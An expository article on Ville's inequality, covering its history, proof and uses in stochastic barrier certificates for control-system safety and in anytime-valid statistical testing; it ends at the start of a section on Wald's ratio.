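# Ville's inequality in barrier certificates and anytime-valid statistics

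## Ville's inequality and the gambler's wealth, 1939 to 1953

Ville's inequality is a theorem of probability about quantities that change randomly over time. If such a quantity starts at 1, never falls below zero and has no tendency to rise, the chance that it ever reaches a level b is at most 1/b. The French mathematician Jean Ville (1910–1989) arrived at the inequality while studying gambling strategies and published it in his 1939 doctoral thesis.

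Most people who use Ville's inequality today use it for one of two purposes. Control engineers want to know whether a system will ever enter a forbidden state, such as a drone hitting a wall in gusty wind. They look for a function of the drone's position and speed that is large at the wall and does not rise on average during the flight. The inequality then caps the chance that the drone ever hits the wall. Statisticians want to know whether a claim is false, and they check the data as they arrive. They keep a running score that would have no tendency to rise if the claim were true. The inequality caps the chance that luck alone ever produces a high score, so a high score is evidence against the claim. Both methods work without an end date fixed in advance.

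### A gambler who cannot borrow

The vocabulary comes from betting. A gambler starts with wealth 1 and bets on a series of coin tosses. Her wealth after n tosses is M(n). The sequence M(0), M(1), M(2) and so on is a random process, which means a sequence of random quantities ordered in time. Before each toss she chooses a stake, using anything she has seen so far. She may not stake more than she has, so M(n) never drops below zero.

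The conditional expectation of the gambler's next wealth is its average over the possible outcomes of the next toss, with everything up to now held fixed. Suppose she holds 3 and stakes 1 on a fair coin at even odds. She will have 4 or 2 with equal chance, so the conditional expectation is 3, which is what she holds now. It would also be 3 if she staked 0.5 or all 3. A process is a martingale if, after every possible history, the conditional expectation of its next value equals its current value.

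If she plays red at European roulette instead, the single zero cuts her chance of winning to 18 in 37, and the conditional expectation falls from 3 to about 2.97. A supermartingale is a process whose expected next value, given the past, is at most its present value, so the term covers both fair and unfavourable games. The prefix can be confusing, because a supermartingale's expected value can fall but not rise. The wealth of a gambler who cannot borrow, in a game that is fair or worse, is a nonnegative supermartingale.

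A stopping time is a moment chosen by a rule that uses only what one has observed so far. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, a textbook by Ramdas and Wang (2025), gives the practical criterion that one knows at each moment whether the rule calls for stopping. "Leave when my wealth first reaches 20" meets this criterion, even though that moment may never come. "Leave just before my first loss" fails it because nobody can follow that rule without seeing the next toss.

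### Von Mises, Ville and Doob

Ville came to gamblers' wealth through a dispute about what randomness is. In 1919 the applied mathematician Richard von Mises had proposed that probability theory should be about infinite random sequences, which he called collectives, much as geometry is about lines and planes. *On the history of martingales in the study of randomness* (Bienvenu, Shafer and Shen, 2009) gives his axioms for a sequence of 1s and 0s. The share of 1s must converge to a limit, and it must converge to the same limit in any infinite subsequence chosen by a rule that decides whether to include each term by looking only at the terms before it. In betting terms, nobody should be able to beat the odds by choosing which tosses to bet on. The alternating sequence 101010… has a limiting share of one half, but taking every second term, starting with the first, picks out only 1s, so von Mises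 did not count it as random.

Taken literally, von Mises's axioms cannot be satisfied, because for any given sequence some rule happens to pick out just the 1s. Abraham Wald, then a young mathematician in Vienna, avoided this problem by admitting only a countable list of rules, which is already more than anyone could write down, and proved in 1937 that collectives then exist. Ville, who had heard Wald on the subject in Karl Menger's Vienna seminar in 1935, found that this left a gap. For any countable list of rules, some collective has a share of 1s that approaches one half from above and never dips below it. A fair coin has probability zero of doing that, because its share of heads keeps crossing one half forever. Wald objected that people who had attacked collectives for excluding some sequences were now attacking them for not excluding enough.

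Ville's remedy was to let the gambler vary the size of her stakes, where von Mises had only let her choose when to play. In a 1955 survey of his own work, which Glenn Shafer later translated as *Summary of the scientific work of Mr. Jean Ville* (2009), Ville traced the idea to a remark by Laplace about a coin that is biased towards an unknown side. Shafer adds the arithmetic in a note. The chance of heads is either 0.55 or 0.45, with equal probability. The gambler stakes 1 on heads at even odds. If she wins she stakes 2 on heads again, and if she loses she stops. Two heads in a row have probability 0.2525, so her expected gain is 3 × 0.2525 − 0.7475 = 0.01. By moving money from one toss to the next, she profits on average without knowing which side the coin favours.

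In Ville's strategies, as Bienvenu and colleagues report them, the gambler starts with one unit of capital and at every trial stakes no more than she has. A sequence counts as random with respect to a strategy if the strategy's wealth stays bounded along it. Ville's inequality makes this definition workable. Because the chance that the wealth ever reaches b is at most 1/b for every b, the chance that it passes every level is zero, so it stays bounded with probability one. Ville also proved a converse: for any event of probability zero, there is a strategy whose wealth grows without limit whenever the event occurs. Gamblers had for centuries used the word "martingale" for doubling one's bet after each loss. Ville applied it first to his strategies and then to the wealth they produce, which is the meaning it still has.

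Ville's work attracted almost no attention. Von Mises admitted that he did not understand the theory, and the probabilist William Feller reviewed Ville's first note in two sentences that showed he did not see its point. Maurice Fréchet, who supervised the thesis, held it back until Ville had added enough conventional analysis to make it respectable. Shafer recounts in *The education of Jean André Ville* (2009) that Ville defended it in March 1939, shortly before the war. Ville then spent a year at the front and another in a German prison camp, and afterwards worked mostly on other subjects.

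The idea survived through the American mathematician Joseph Doob, who reviewed Ville's book in 1939 and gave him full credit for the concept. Doob did not use collectives. He developed martingales into a general theory within the axioms that Andrei Kolmogorov had published in 1933, which treat a probability as a measure on sets of outcomes and require no underlying random sequence. His treatise *Stochastic Processes* (1953) included a long chapter on martingales and made them a standard tool. By then collectives had almost disappeared from mathematics, along with the argument for which Ville had needed the inequality, but the inequality itself survived.

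### The inequality and its proof

Let M be a nonnegative supermartingale with M(0) = 1, and let b be any number above 1. Then

P( M(n) ≥ b for some n ) ≤ 1/b.

*Bits per Spike as a Betting Game* (2026), a paper on neural data analysis, illustrates this with repeated play. If the gambler restarts the game a very large number of times and every replay runs forever, at most 1 in 20 of the wealth paths will ever reach 20.

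To prove the inequality, let T be the first toss after which her wealth is at least b, with T infinite if that never happens. T is a stopping time. Fix a horizon N, and suppose the gambler stops betting at T or N, whichever comes first.

Her expected wealth on leaving is at most 1. To see why, add up her gains toss by toss, as de la Peña, Ly and colleagues (2026) do in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*:

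wealth on leaving = 1 + the sum, over n from 1 to N, of [M(n) − M(n−1)] × (1 if T ≥ n, otherwise 0).

She plays toss n only if her wealth has not crossed b in the first n − 1 tosses, which she knows before toss n begins. Given what she knows, the expected gain from toss n is zero or negative, because M is a supermartingale. The tosses she sits out contribute nothing. So no term in the sum has a positive expectation.

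Now split the outcomes. If she crossed by time N, she leaves with at least b. If she did not, she leaves with at least 0. Her expected wealth on leaving is therefore at least b × P(T ≤ N), and since it is also at most 1,

P(T ≤ N) ≤ 1/b.

As N grows without limit, the probability that she has crossed by time N never decreases, and it converges to the probability that she ever crosses. Each probability in this sequence is at most 1/b, so the probability that she ever crosses is also at most 1/b, which completes the proof.

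The horizon N dropped out because the bound on expected wealth never depended on it. More generally, by Doob's optional stopping theorem, no stopping rule can raise the expected value of a nonnegative supermartingale above its starting value. Ramdas and Wang point out that because the process is nonnegative, the theorem holds for every stopping time, including rules that may never stop. Without nonnegativity, the theorem would need extra conditions on the rule or the process.

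If the gambler starts with a fixed wealth m below b, her chance of ever reaching b is at most m/b. The same argument applies at any later moment, using her current wealth as m. If she has 5 now, her chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1/4. When her starting wealth is random, the bound uses its average. Wang and Ramdas (2024), in *The extended Ville's inequality for nonintegrable nonnegative supermartingales*, sharpen this bound by replacing any starting value above b with b before averaging. Suppose she starts with 100 with probability 1/100 and with nothing otherwise. Her average starting wealth is 1, so the ordinary bound on her chance of reaching 20 is 1/20. The sharper bound is 1/100, which is her exact chance, because she either starts above 20 or has nothing to bet.

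### Two gamblers

The bound 1/b can be exact. A gambler who starts with 1 and stakes everything on every fair toss either doubles her wealth or loses it all each time, so she reaches 16 only by winning the first four tosses. The probability of that is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/16, which equals the bound for b = 16.

A more careful gambler stakes 10% of her wealth each time. A win multiplies her wealth by 1.1 and a loss multiplies it by 0.9, so a win and a loss together leave her with 99% of what she had. Her average wealth stays at 1 for ever, but along almost every path the small losses pile up and her wealth dwindles towards zero. Sooner or later she has either crossed 20 or has next to nothing. The game is fair, so her expected wealth on leaving is exactly 1, and in the long run all of that comes from the paths that crossed:

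1 = P(she ever crosses 20) × (her average wealth at the moment of crossing).

If she always landed on exactly 20, the chance would be 1/20, but no sequence of wins and losses gives exactly 20. For example, 31 straight wins bring her to 19.2 and the next takes her to 21.1. Her wealth is below 20 before the toss that carries her over, so it is below 22 afterwards, and the chance of crossing lies between 1/22, about 4.5%, and 5%. Averaging over her possible wealth after that toss gives about 4.8%.

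Here the whole gap between the bound and the true probability comes from the jump past the line. Ramdas and Wang give an example without jumps, a continuous-time process driven by Brownian motion (the mathematical model of a continuously jittering particle), for which the inequality holds with equality. The gap also widens if the game is unfavourable or if wealth stays below the line without tending to zero. De la Peña and colleagues give an exact formula that accounts for all three effects.

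### One look, many looks, unlimited looks

Markov's inequality, a much older result, bounds the same wealth at a single moment. For any fixed n chosen beforehand, the chance that M(n) is at least b is at most the expected value of M(n) divided by b, which here is at most 1/b. Someone who watches the wealth after every toss needs more than that. The crude fix is a union bound: the chance that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their chances. Over T looks this gives T/b, which grows with every extra look. To hold the chance of a false crossing at 5% over 1,000 tosses, the union bound needs the line at 20,000. Ville's inequality needs it at 20, for 1,000 tosses or for infinitely many. (One can stretch a union bound over unlimited time by giving later looks ever smaller shares of the 5%, but then the line has to rise as time goes on.)

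Koolen, Pérez-Ortiz and Lardy (2025), in *A Generalisation of Ville's Inequality to Monotonic Lower Bounds and Thresholds*, use the worst case to explain why checking the gambler's wealth any number of times does not weaken the bound. The worst case is a gambler who plays double-or-nothing, or something like it. She makes a single all-or-nothing attempt to reach the threshold. If it fails, she has no money left, so later tosses add nothing to her chance.

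This bound depends on following the same money throughout. Suppose that each day a new gambler brings 1 unit and buys a ticket that pays 20 with probability 1/20. Each day there is a 5% chance of seeing a gambler with 20, the most Markov's inequality allows. Within 14 days the chance of having seen one passes 51%, and in the long run it is certain. Each day's wealth has expected value 1, but the sequence of daily wealths is not a supermartingale, because the next day's expected wealth is still 1 after a gambler loses everything. Practitioners do make the mistake of applying Ville's inequality in such cases. *Time-Uniform Self-Normalized Concentration for Discounted Least Squares* (2026) warns that the inequality requires one nonnegative supermartingale running through time, and that a collection of bounds valid separately at each time is not enough.

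### Why the wealth needs a floor

With unlimited credit, the gambler can use the old doubling strategy. She starts with 1, stakes 1 on a fair toss, doubles the stake after each loss, and stops after her first win. That win repays every earlier loss and adds 1, so she finishes with 2. Since a fair coin eventually comes up in her favour, she reaches 2 with probability one, whereas Ville's inequality would allow a probability of at most one half. Her wealth is still a martingale because every bet is fair.

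The proof fails because it assumes that the gambler's wealth is at least 0 on every path that has not crossed the threshold. After N straight losses, which have probability 1/2^N, she holds 2 − 2^N. After ten losses, a 1 in 1,024 event, she owes 1,022. However large N becomes, the losing path contributes almost −1 to her average wealth, which offsets the near-certain 2 and keeps the average at 1. She is certain to win only because a lender will cover any loss. With unlimited credit, a gambler who stakes one unit every time also reaches 20 with probability one, but more slowly.

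Limited credit weakens the bound less than unlimited credit does. If the gambler can never owe more than c, her wealth plus c is a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at 1 + c and reaches b + c exactly when her wealth reaches b. By Ville's inequality, her chance of reaching b is therefore at most (1 + c)/(b + c). With a credit of 18, her chance of reaching 20 could be as high as 19/38 = 1/2, compared with 1/20 without credit. Similarly, if her wealth has a positive floor, subtracting the floor tightens the bound. As de la Peña and colleagues note, if her wealth can never fall below 1/2, her chance of reaching 2 is at most 1/3 instead of 1/2.

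Koolen and colleagues took up the harder case, in which the floor itself falls as time passes. Let f(n) be the credit available at time n and g(n) the line she wants to reach, both of which may grow but never shrink. For a gambler who starts at 1, somewhere between the floor and the line, the chance of ever reaching the line is at most

1 − (g(0) − 1)/(g(0) + f(0)) × the product, over n ≥ 1, of (g(n) + f(n−1))/(g(n) + f(n)).

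With no credit and a fixed line b, the product is 1 and the formula returns 1/b. The formula gives the best possible bound, because Koolen and colleagues construct a gambler who attains it. She sits at her credit limit, and whenever the lender extends it, she risks the whole extension on one jump to the line. If she misses, she drops to the new limit and waits. Each extension gives her another independent attempt, so a falling floor brings back the penalty for repeated looks that a fixed floor had removed. If the credit grows without limit while the line stays fixed, the product shrinks to zero and the bound becomes a trivial 1. The same happens if the line rises in proportion to the credit. The line has to grow faster than the credit, for instance like its square, for the bound to be below 1.

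Koolen and colleagues prove the upper bound by applying Ville's original inequality to a second, nonnegative process that they build from the gambler's wealth. The 1939 result was therefore enough in principle to prove the bound, but one would have had to guess the second process, whose value at any moment depends on the whole future course of the credit and the line.

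## Bounding the chance that a known system escapes, 1965 to 2025

To apply Ville's inequality to a drone in gusty wind, an engineer needs a quantity that behaves like the wealth of a gambler who cannot borrow. She gets it by choosing a suitable function of the drone's state, the numbers (such as position, speed and tilt) that determine how it will move next, apart from the wind. The control theorist Harold Kushner took this approach in a 1965 paper, *On the stability of stochastic dynamical systems*, and developed it in his 1967 book *Stochastic Stability and Control*.

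### Energy that falls on average

Kushner built on a method that Aleksandr Lyapunov published in 1892 for systems without randomness. The energy of a pendulum with friction never rises, so if it starts with less energy than it needs to reach the top of its circle, it will never go over the top. This follows without solving the equations of motion. Lyapunov's "second method" extends the argument to systems with no obvious energy by replacing energy with any function of the state that never rises along the motion.

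The argument fails when there is noise, because a gust can add energy to the pendulum at any moment. Kushner therefore required only that the function not rise on average. Kushner's early report, *Stochastic Stability and the Design of Feedback Controls*, presents the method as an aid to designing and analysing feedback controls, the rules by which a machine sets its motors from its current state.

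With this weaker requirement, the engineer has to look only one step ahead. At each state, she averages the function over the possible next states. If the average never exceeds the function's present value, the function's value along the system's path is a nonnegative supermartingale, and Ville's inequality bounds the chance that it ever reaches a given level. The check works only if the present state determines the probabilities of the next one. If gusts persist from one second to the next, she has to include the wind speed in the state.

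### Three conditions and a frozen system

Control engineers now call such a function a barrier certificate, once it is scaled to be at least 1 wherever the system is unsafe. The name comes from Stephen Prajna, Ali Jadbabaie and George Pappas, who presented the version for random systems at a conference in December 2004 and gave a fuller account in *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (2007).

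For a system that moves in separate steps, let x(n) be the state after n steps. A function B of the state is a barrier certificate if

- B(x) ≥ 0 at every state x;
- B(x) ≥ 1 at every unsafe state x;
- at every safe state x, the expected value of B after the next step is at most B(x).

The requirement on the expected value is the drift condition. If B meets all three conditions, then a system that starts in a safe state x0 satisfies

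P( x(n) is unsafe for some n ) ≤ B(x0).

The drift condition covers only safe states, so B(x(n)) may rise in expectation after the system escapes and need not be a supermartingale. We can fix this by freezing the process at the first exit. Let M(n) equal B(x(n)) up to and including the moment the system first enters an unsafe state, and stay constant afterwards. The drift condition ensures that M does not rise in expectation before the exit, so M is a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at B(x0). If the system ever escapes, M is at least 1 at that moment. By Ville's inequality, the chance that M ever reaches 1 is at most B(x0), so the chance of escape is also at most B(x0). Freezing does not affect the result because it changes M only after the system has escaped.

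*Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applies these conditions to systems controlled by deep neural networks (DNNs). It shows that a system starting at x0 has a chance of at least 1 − B(x0) of staying safe forever. If the engineer knows only that the system starts in a given set, she uses the largest value of B on that set.

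### A random walk that drifts away from danger

Take a particle on the whole numbers that starts at 0. At each step it moves up by 1 with probability 0.4 and down by 1 with probability 0.6, and it is unsafe at +10. Let B(x) = 1.5^(x−10). This is positive everywhere and equals 1 at +10. A step up multiplies it by 1.5 and a step down divides it by 1.5, so the expected next value is B(x) times

0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 / 1.5 = 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.

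The drift condition holds with equality at every state, so the chance that the particle ever reaches +10 is at most B(0) = 1.5^(−10) = (2/3)^10, about 1.7%.

In this case the bound is exact. The particle moves one unit at a time, so it cannot jump past +10, and B is exactly 1 when it arrives. On paths that never arrive, the particle drifts down without limit and B tends to zero, like the wealth of the gambler who stakes 10% each time. The expected value of B stays at (2/3)^10 and comes entirely from the paths that escape, so the probability of escape is exactly (2/3)^10.

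Replacing 1.5 with 1.2 gives another certificate for the same particle. The multiplier is 0.48 + 0.5 = 0.98, which is below 1, so the drift condition holds. The bound is weaker, however, at 1.2^(−10), or about 16%. With 1.6 the multiplier is 1.015, so the function is not a certificate.

The bound also depends on the chance of a step up being no higher than the assumed 0.4. If the true chance is 0.45, the multiplier for 1.5^(x−10) becomes 1.04 and the proof fails. The escape probability is then (0.45/0.55)^10, about 13%, almost eight times the 1.7% that the engineer computed. If the chance is always 0.4 or less, the multiplier is at most 1, so the 1.7% bound holds even if the chance changes from step to step in the least favourable way.

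Ghanbarpour and Sankaranarayanan (2025) develop this idea in general in *Characterization of Safety in Stochastic Difference Inclusions using Barrier Functions*. In one of their examples, a water tank, rainfall is random with known odds, while monthly demand may lie anywhere in a given range. They require the drift condition to hold for the worst demand in that range. An engineer can use such a certificate without knowing the system exactly, as long as she can name a range that contains the true values.

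### Searching for a certificate by computer

Few systems are simple enough for anyone to guess a certificate. Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas turned the search into an optimisation problem that a computer can solve, mainly for systems that move in continuous time. There the drift condition concerns a rate of change. For a system that follows dx = f(x)dt + g(x)dw, where dw is Brownian noise, it reads

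(∂B/∂x) f(x) + ½ Tr( g(x)ᵀ (∂²B/∂x²) g(x) ) ≤ 0.

The first term is the change in B along the noise-free motion, and the second is the average effect of the noise, which is positive where B curves upwards.

Suppose that f, g and B are polynomials and that polynomial inequalities describe the safe and unsafe sets. Each condition then requires that some polynomial is never negative on some set. This is hard to check in general, but a polynomial is never negative if it can be written as a sum of squares, as in x² − 2xy + 2y² = (x − y)² + y². Finding a sum of squares is a convex optimisation problem, so a search cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. The computer adjusts the coefficients of B and the squares together to make the largest value of B on the starting set as small as it can. The result is a bound and an algebraic proof of it.

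An example from a doctoral thesis by Prajna (2005), *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification*, amounts to a weight on a stiffening spring with friction and random pushes. With x1 for position and x2 for velocity, the equations are

dx1 = x2 dt, dx2 = (−x1 − x2 − 0.5 x1³) dt + σ dw.

The weight starts almost at rest, within 0.1 of the point (−2, 0), and is unsafe if its velocity reaches 2.25. Without noise it stays safe and comes to rest at the origin. Prajna computed upper bounds on the escape probability for three strengths of noise and four limits on the degree of the polynomial B:

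| Noise σ | Degree 4 | Degree 6 | Degree 8 | Degree 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.847 | 0.792 | 0.771 |
| 0.25 | 0.848 | 0.616 | 0.472 | 0.412 |
| 0.1 | 0.824 | 0.450 | 0.257 | 0.157 |

Each row uses the same system and changes only the set of functions that the computer may use. For σ = 0.1 the bound falls from 82% to 16% for the same weight, so a bound of 82% is weak evidence of danger. The entry of 1 at the top left means that the search found nothing better than the constant function B = 1, which meets the conditions for every system and gives no useful bound. Prajna warns in a related context that a failed search does not show that the system can reach the forbidden states, since the polynomials may have too low a degree.

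Raising the degree adds coefficients, especially when there are many variables. A polynomial in two variables has 15 coefficients at degree 4 and 66 at degree 10, while one in ten variables has 1,001 and 184,756. Some newer work avoids polynomials for this reason. Zhi and colleagues use a neural network as B. They fit it to a sample of states, then use a separate program to check that the conditions hold at all states.

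### The smallest certificate

The bound is valid, so no choice of function can bring it below the escape probability. The escape probability is itself a certificate, so it is the smallest one.

Let p(x) be the chance that a system now in state x is ever unsafe. Then p is the smallest barrier certificate. It is never negative, and it equals 1 at unsafe states. A system in a safe state must take at least one step before it can escape, so p(x) is the average of p over the possible next states, and the drift condition holds with equality. Any other certificate B satisfies B(x) ≥ p(x) at safe states because B(x) bounds the escape probability from x, and at unsafe states because B is at least 1 there.

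When the number of states is small, one can solve for p directly. Bujorianu, Wisniewski and Boulougouris (2021), in *Stochastic Safety for Markov Chains*, give an example in which state 3 is forbidden and the episode ends safely if the system reaches state 4. From state 1 the system stays put with probability 0.3, moves to state 2 with probability 0.4 and moves to state 4 with probability 0.3. From state 2 it stays put with probability 0.4, moves to state 3 with probability 0.1 and moves to state 4 with probability 0.5. Since p is 1 at state 3 and 0 at state 4,

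p(2) = 0.4 p(2) + 0.1, so p(2) = 1/6,

p(1) = 0.3 p(1) + 0.4 p(2), so p(1) = 2/21, about 9.5%.

Bujorianu and colleagues also point out that the smaller of two certificates' values at each state is itself a certificate. The average of the smaller value cannot exceed the average of either one, so the drift condition still holds. An engineer can therefore combine a certificate that is tight near the wall with one that is tight far from it.

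An unlimited-time bound below 1 therefore exists exactly when escape is not certain. If the particle's chance of a step up is 0.5 instead of 0.4, it reaches +10 with probability one, just as a gambler with unlimited credit eventually reaches 20. Every certificate for it is then at least 1 at every state, so no search can find one that gives a bound below 1.

### When escape is certain

In theory, many machines are certain to escape eventually. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (Cosner, Culbertson and Ames, 2024) gives a minimal example. At each step, a controller may place a point anywhere on a line, and noise then shifts it by an amount drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The point is safe within a distance of 1 from the origin. The controller's best strategy is to place the point at the origin every time, but the noise still carries it out of the safe region with a probability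 above 30% at each step. The chance of staying safe for ten steps is about 2%.

A wider safe set delays escape but does not prevent it. If the point is safe within a distance of 6, the chance of escape per step drops to about 2 in a billion. The average wait is then about 500 million steps, which may be longer than the machine will last, but the probability of escape over unlimited time is still 1. Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023) state the general rule in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*. If the disturbances have no upper limit, a system eventually leaves any bounded set, because one disturbance will be large enough to push it out in a single step. Fochesato, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis of safety certificates for discrete-time uncertain systems via convex optimization*, therefore design controllers for unlimited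 time only when the noise has a known maximum size, and for a fixed number of steps otherwise.

Prajna's bounds for the spring have no time limit, even though Brownian noise has no maximum size. They are consistent with the rule because he stops the process as soon as the weight comes within 0.5 of the origin or leaves the region he models. His 0.157 is an upper bound on the chance that the weight moves too fast before the process stops. If the weight kept shaking around the origin forever, the noise would eventually push its velocity past 2.25.

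A useful unlimited-time bound is possible under unbounded noise if the system can keep moving away from danger. Suppose each step of the random walk is normal with mean −0.2 and variance 1. Then e^(0.4(x−10)) is a certificate, and a walk starting at 0 has at most an e^(−4) chance, about 1.8%, of ever passing +10. In a bounded safe set the system cannot keep moving away, so its chance of escape at each step never falls below some fixed positive number.

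Bounded noise does not guarantee safety either. Suppose the original particle cannot go below 0, so that a downward step at 0 leaves it there. From any safe state, ten upward steps in a row take it to +10 or beyond. Any given ten steps are all upward with probability 0.4^10, about 1 in 9,500, so over an unlimited time the particle escapes with probability 1.

### Bounds for a limited time

When escape is certain in the long run, the engineer can still bound the chance of escape within T steps. She relaxes the drift condition and lets B rise by up to a constant c per step in expectation. Then

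P( the system escapes within T steps ) ≤ B(x0) + cT.

The proof adds to B the term c(T − n), which bounds the total expected rise in B over the remaining steps. With the system frozen at its first exit as before, let M(n) be the value of B at the frozen state plus c(T − n). In each step, the expected rise in B is at most c and the added term falls by c, so M does not rise in expectation. M is nonnegative up to step T, starts at B(x0) + cT, and is at least 1 at the moment of escape. By Ville's inequality, the chance of escape within T steps is therefore at most B(x0) + cT.

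For the particle with a floor, the old function 1.5^(x−10) still works everywhere except at 0. There, a step up multiplies it by 1.5 and a step down leaves it unchanged, so its expected value rises by 20%, from 0.0173 to 0.0208, and c is about 0.0035. Over 100 steps, the bound is 0.017 + 0.347, or about 36%.

A better function uses the average time to escape. Starting from 0, the particle takes about 800 steps on average to reach +10. Let h(x) be the average number of steps to escape from x, and let B(x) = 1 − h(x)/800. Each step reduces the expected remaining time by one, so B rises by exactly 1/800 in expectation. Since B(0) is 0, the chance of escape from 0 within T steps is at most T/800. For 100 steps that is 12.5%, against an exact value of about 9.7%. At 800 steps the bound reaches 100% and gives no information, although the particle has about a 37% chance of still being safe.

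### Bounds that approach 1

A straight line is the wrong shape for long horizons. A system that runs a small, constant risk at each step survives with a probability that shrinks by a constant factor, so its escape probability climbs towards 1 ever more slowly. Recent work has therefore favoured a different relaxation of the drift condition, under which the expected next value of B may be as large as (1 − β)B(x) + β for some small β. If B(x0) is at most 1, the bound becomes

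P( the system escapes within T steps ) ≤ 1 − (1 − β)^T × (1 − B(x0)).

This is the escape probability of a system that starts with a risk of B(x0) and adds an independent risk of β at every step. For the particle with a floor, the best function of this type has β of about 0.00128 and is again 0 at the starting point. The two kinds of bound compare as follows:

| Steps | B(x0) + cT, best c | 1 − (1 − β)^T × (1 − B(x0)), best β | Exact |
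| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 12.5% | 12.0% | 9.7% |
| 800 | 100% | 64% | 63% |

In 2023, Cosner and colleagues used Ville's inequality to derive bounds of this type from results that go back to Kushner. They measure safety by a margin h, which is positive in the safe set and never exceeds a maximum M. The ratio h/M corresponds to 1 − B. If the expected margin after each step is at least a fraction α of its current value, the chance of escape within T steps is at most 1 − α^T × h(x0)/M.

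Cosner and colleagues use the condition to choose actions as well as to judge them. At every step, a program changes the action that the robot's planner proposes as little as possible while meeting the requirement on the expected margin. If the margin is highest in the middle of the safe set and falls off ever more steeply towards the edges, the expected margin is lower than the margin at the average next state, so using the margin at the average state would overstate safety. They correct for the difference and test the method on a simulated four-legged robot that walks along a narrow path.

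These bounds use only the average change in the margin. They must therefore allow for the whole margin being lost in one step, so they can be loose for a machine that moves only a little at a time. In 2024 Cosner and colleagues replaced Ville's inequality with one that David Freedman proved in 1975, which also uses limits on the variance of each step and on how far a step can fall below its expected value. Suppose that a margin has a maximum of 10, starts at 5 and has no downward tendency. Ville's inequality bounds the chance of escape by 50%. If no step falls more than 1 below its expected value and each step has a standard deviation of 0.1, Freedman's inequality bounds the chance of escape within 100 steps by 0.3%. If the standard deviation is 0.5, Freedman's bound is 63%, which is worse than Ville's.

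Freedman's proof improves the bound by applying the same supermartingale argument to an exponential function of the process. For the random walk, 1.5^(x−10) is such a function. An engineer who uses the margin itself as her certificate gets a loose bound largely because of that choice.

### The exact answer, one step at a time

Chen, Li and Yin (2025), in *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates*, give a second proof of the bound B(x0) + cT and the bound that approaches 1, using dynamic programming instead of supermartingales and Ville's inequality. Dynamic programming solves a problem over many steps by working backwards from the last one.

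Let V(k, x) be the chance that a system in state x escapes within k steps. V(0, x) is 1 if x is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. V(k+1, x) is 1 if x is unsafe, and otherwise it is the average of V(k, ·) over the possible next states. Applying this rule T times gives the exact probability of escape within T steps. For the particle with a floor, the calculation takes 100 rounds of arithmetic on ten numbers and gives the 9.7%.

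A certificate bounds these exact values from above in every round. Suppose B rises by at most c per step on average, and V(k, x) ≤ B(x) + ck at every state for some k. The inequality holds for k = 0 because B is at least 1 on unsafe states and nonnegative elsewhere. At a safe state, V(k+1, x) is the average of V(k, ·) over the next states, so it is at most the average of B plus ck, which is at most B(x) + c + ck. At an unsafe state, V(k+1, x) is 1 and B(x) is at least 1. The inequality therefore holds for k + 1, and after T rounds it gives the bound B(x0) + cT. The bound that approaches 1 follows in the same way.

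Such bounds lose accuracy because each round of the proof replaces an exact average with an upper bound, and the excess accumulates. Chen and colleagues found one avoidable source of this loss. The exact value at an unsafe state is 1 in every round, but older bounds also required their general formula to stay above 1 there, which restricted the constants in the drift condition. They relax this restriction and obtain tighter bounds.

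As the number of steps grows, V(k, x) rises towards the chance of ever escaping, which is the smallest certificate. Dynamic programming could therefore replace certificates if its table were small enough to compute, but a drone with 12 state variables and 100 grid points for each would need 10^24 entries in every round. A certificate is a single function that has to satisfy three conditions, and engineers accept its looser bound because they can finish the calculation.

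Several groups have looked for something between the two. For continuous time, *A New Framework for Bounding Reachability Probabilities of Continuous-time Stochastic Systems* (2023) relaxes the differential equation that the exact probability satisfies to an inequality, without using the supermartingale argument. The method gives both lower and upper bounds on the escape probability. One cannot tell from an upper bound alone, such as Prajna's 0.157, whether the true risk is 15% or 0.1%. *Safety verification of discrete-time stochastic systems* divides the state space into cells and gives B a constant value in each. Linear programming can then find these values, and the results provably approach the best possible certificate, but the number of cells grows quickly with the number of state variables.

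## Tests that can be stopped at any time, 1967 to 2025

An engineer who bounds an escape probability takes the chances of the system's next step as given. A statistician instead has observations and a claim about the chances that produced them, such as "this coin is fair" or "this machine fails in at most 10% of runs", and asks whether the observations refute the claim. Statisticians call this claim the null hypothesis.

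### Looking until the test rejects

The ordinary way to test whether a coin is fair is to fix a number of tosses n, count the heads and compute

Z(n) = (heads − n/2) / (√n/2).

For a fair coin, Z(n) is roughly normal with mean 0 and variance 1, so a test that rejects fairness whenever Z(n) is more than 1.96 from zero will reject a fair coin about 5% of the time.

The 5% applies only if she looks once, after a number of tosses she chose beforehand. If she looks halfway and again at the end, and rejects if either result is significant, her chance of rejecting a fair coin is about 8%. With ten evenly spaced looks it is 19%, and with a hundred it is 37%. If she looks after every toss and keeps tossing until she rejects, she is certain to reject eventually. The first 100 tosses make up only 1% of the first 10,000, so Z(10,000) hardly depends on Z(100), and Z(1,000,000) hardly depends on either.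 Each hundredfold increase in the data therefore gives her an almost independent 5% chance of a false rejection.

In *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) trace complaints about checking results repeatedly while collecting data to 1940, when William Feller saw the practice in studies of extrasensory perception. The statistician Frank Anscombe called it "sampling to a foregone conclusion" in 1954, but it persisted. In an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists, published in 2012, 56% admitted to deciding whether to collect more data after checking whether their results were significant. Dana Carney, who led a well-known 2010 study of the benefits of "power posing", later disavowed its conclusion, partly for this reason. Her team had run about 25 subjects, then 10, then 7, then 5, checking the effect along the way, which seemed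 at the time like a way to save money.

Researchers look at their data before a study ends because stopping early can save money. Ramdas and Wang add that a ban on this practice would be impossible to enforce, because readers can rarely tell from a published article when the researchers looked. They prefer tests that remain valid however often researchers look at the data.

### Wald's ratio

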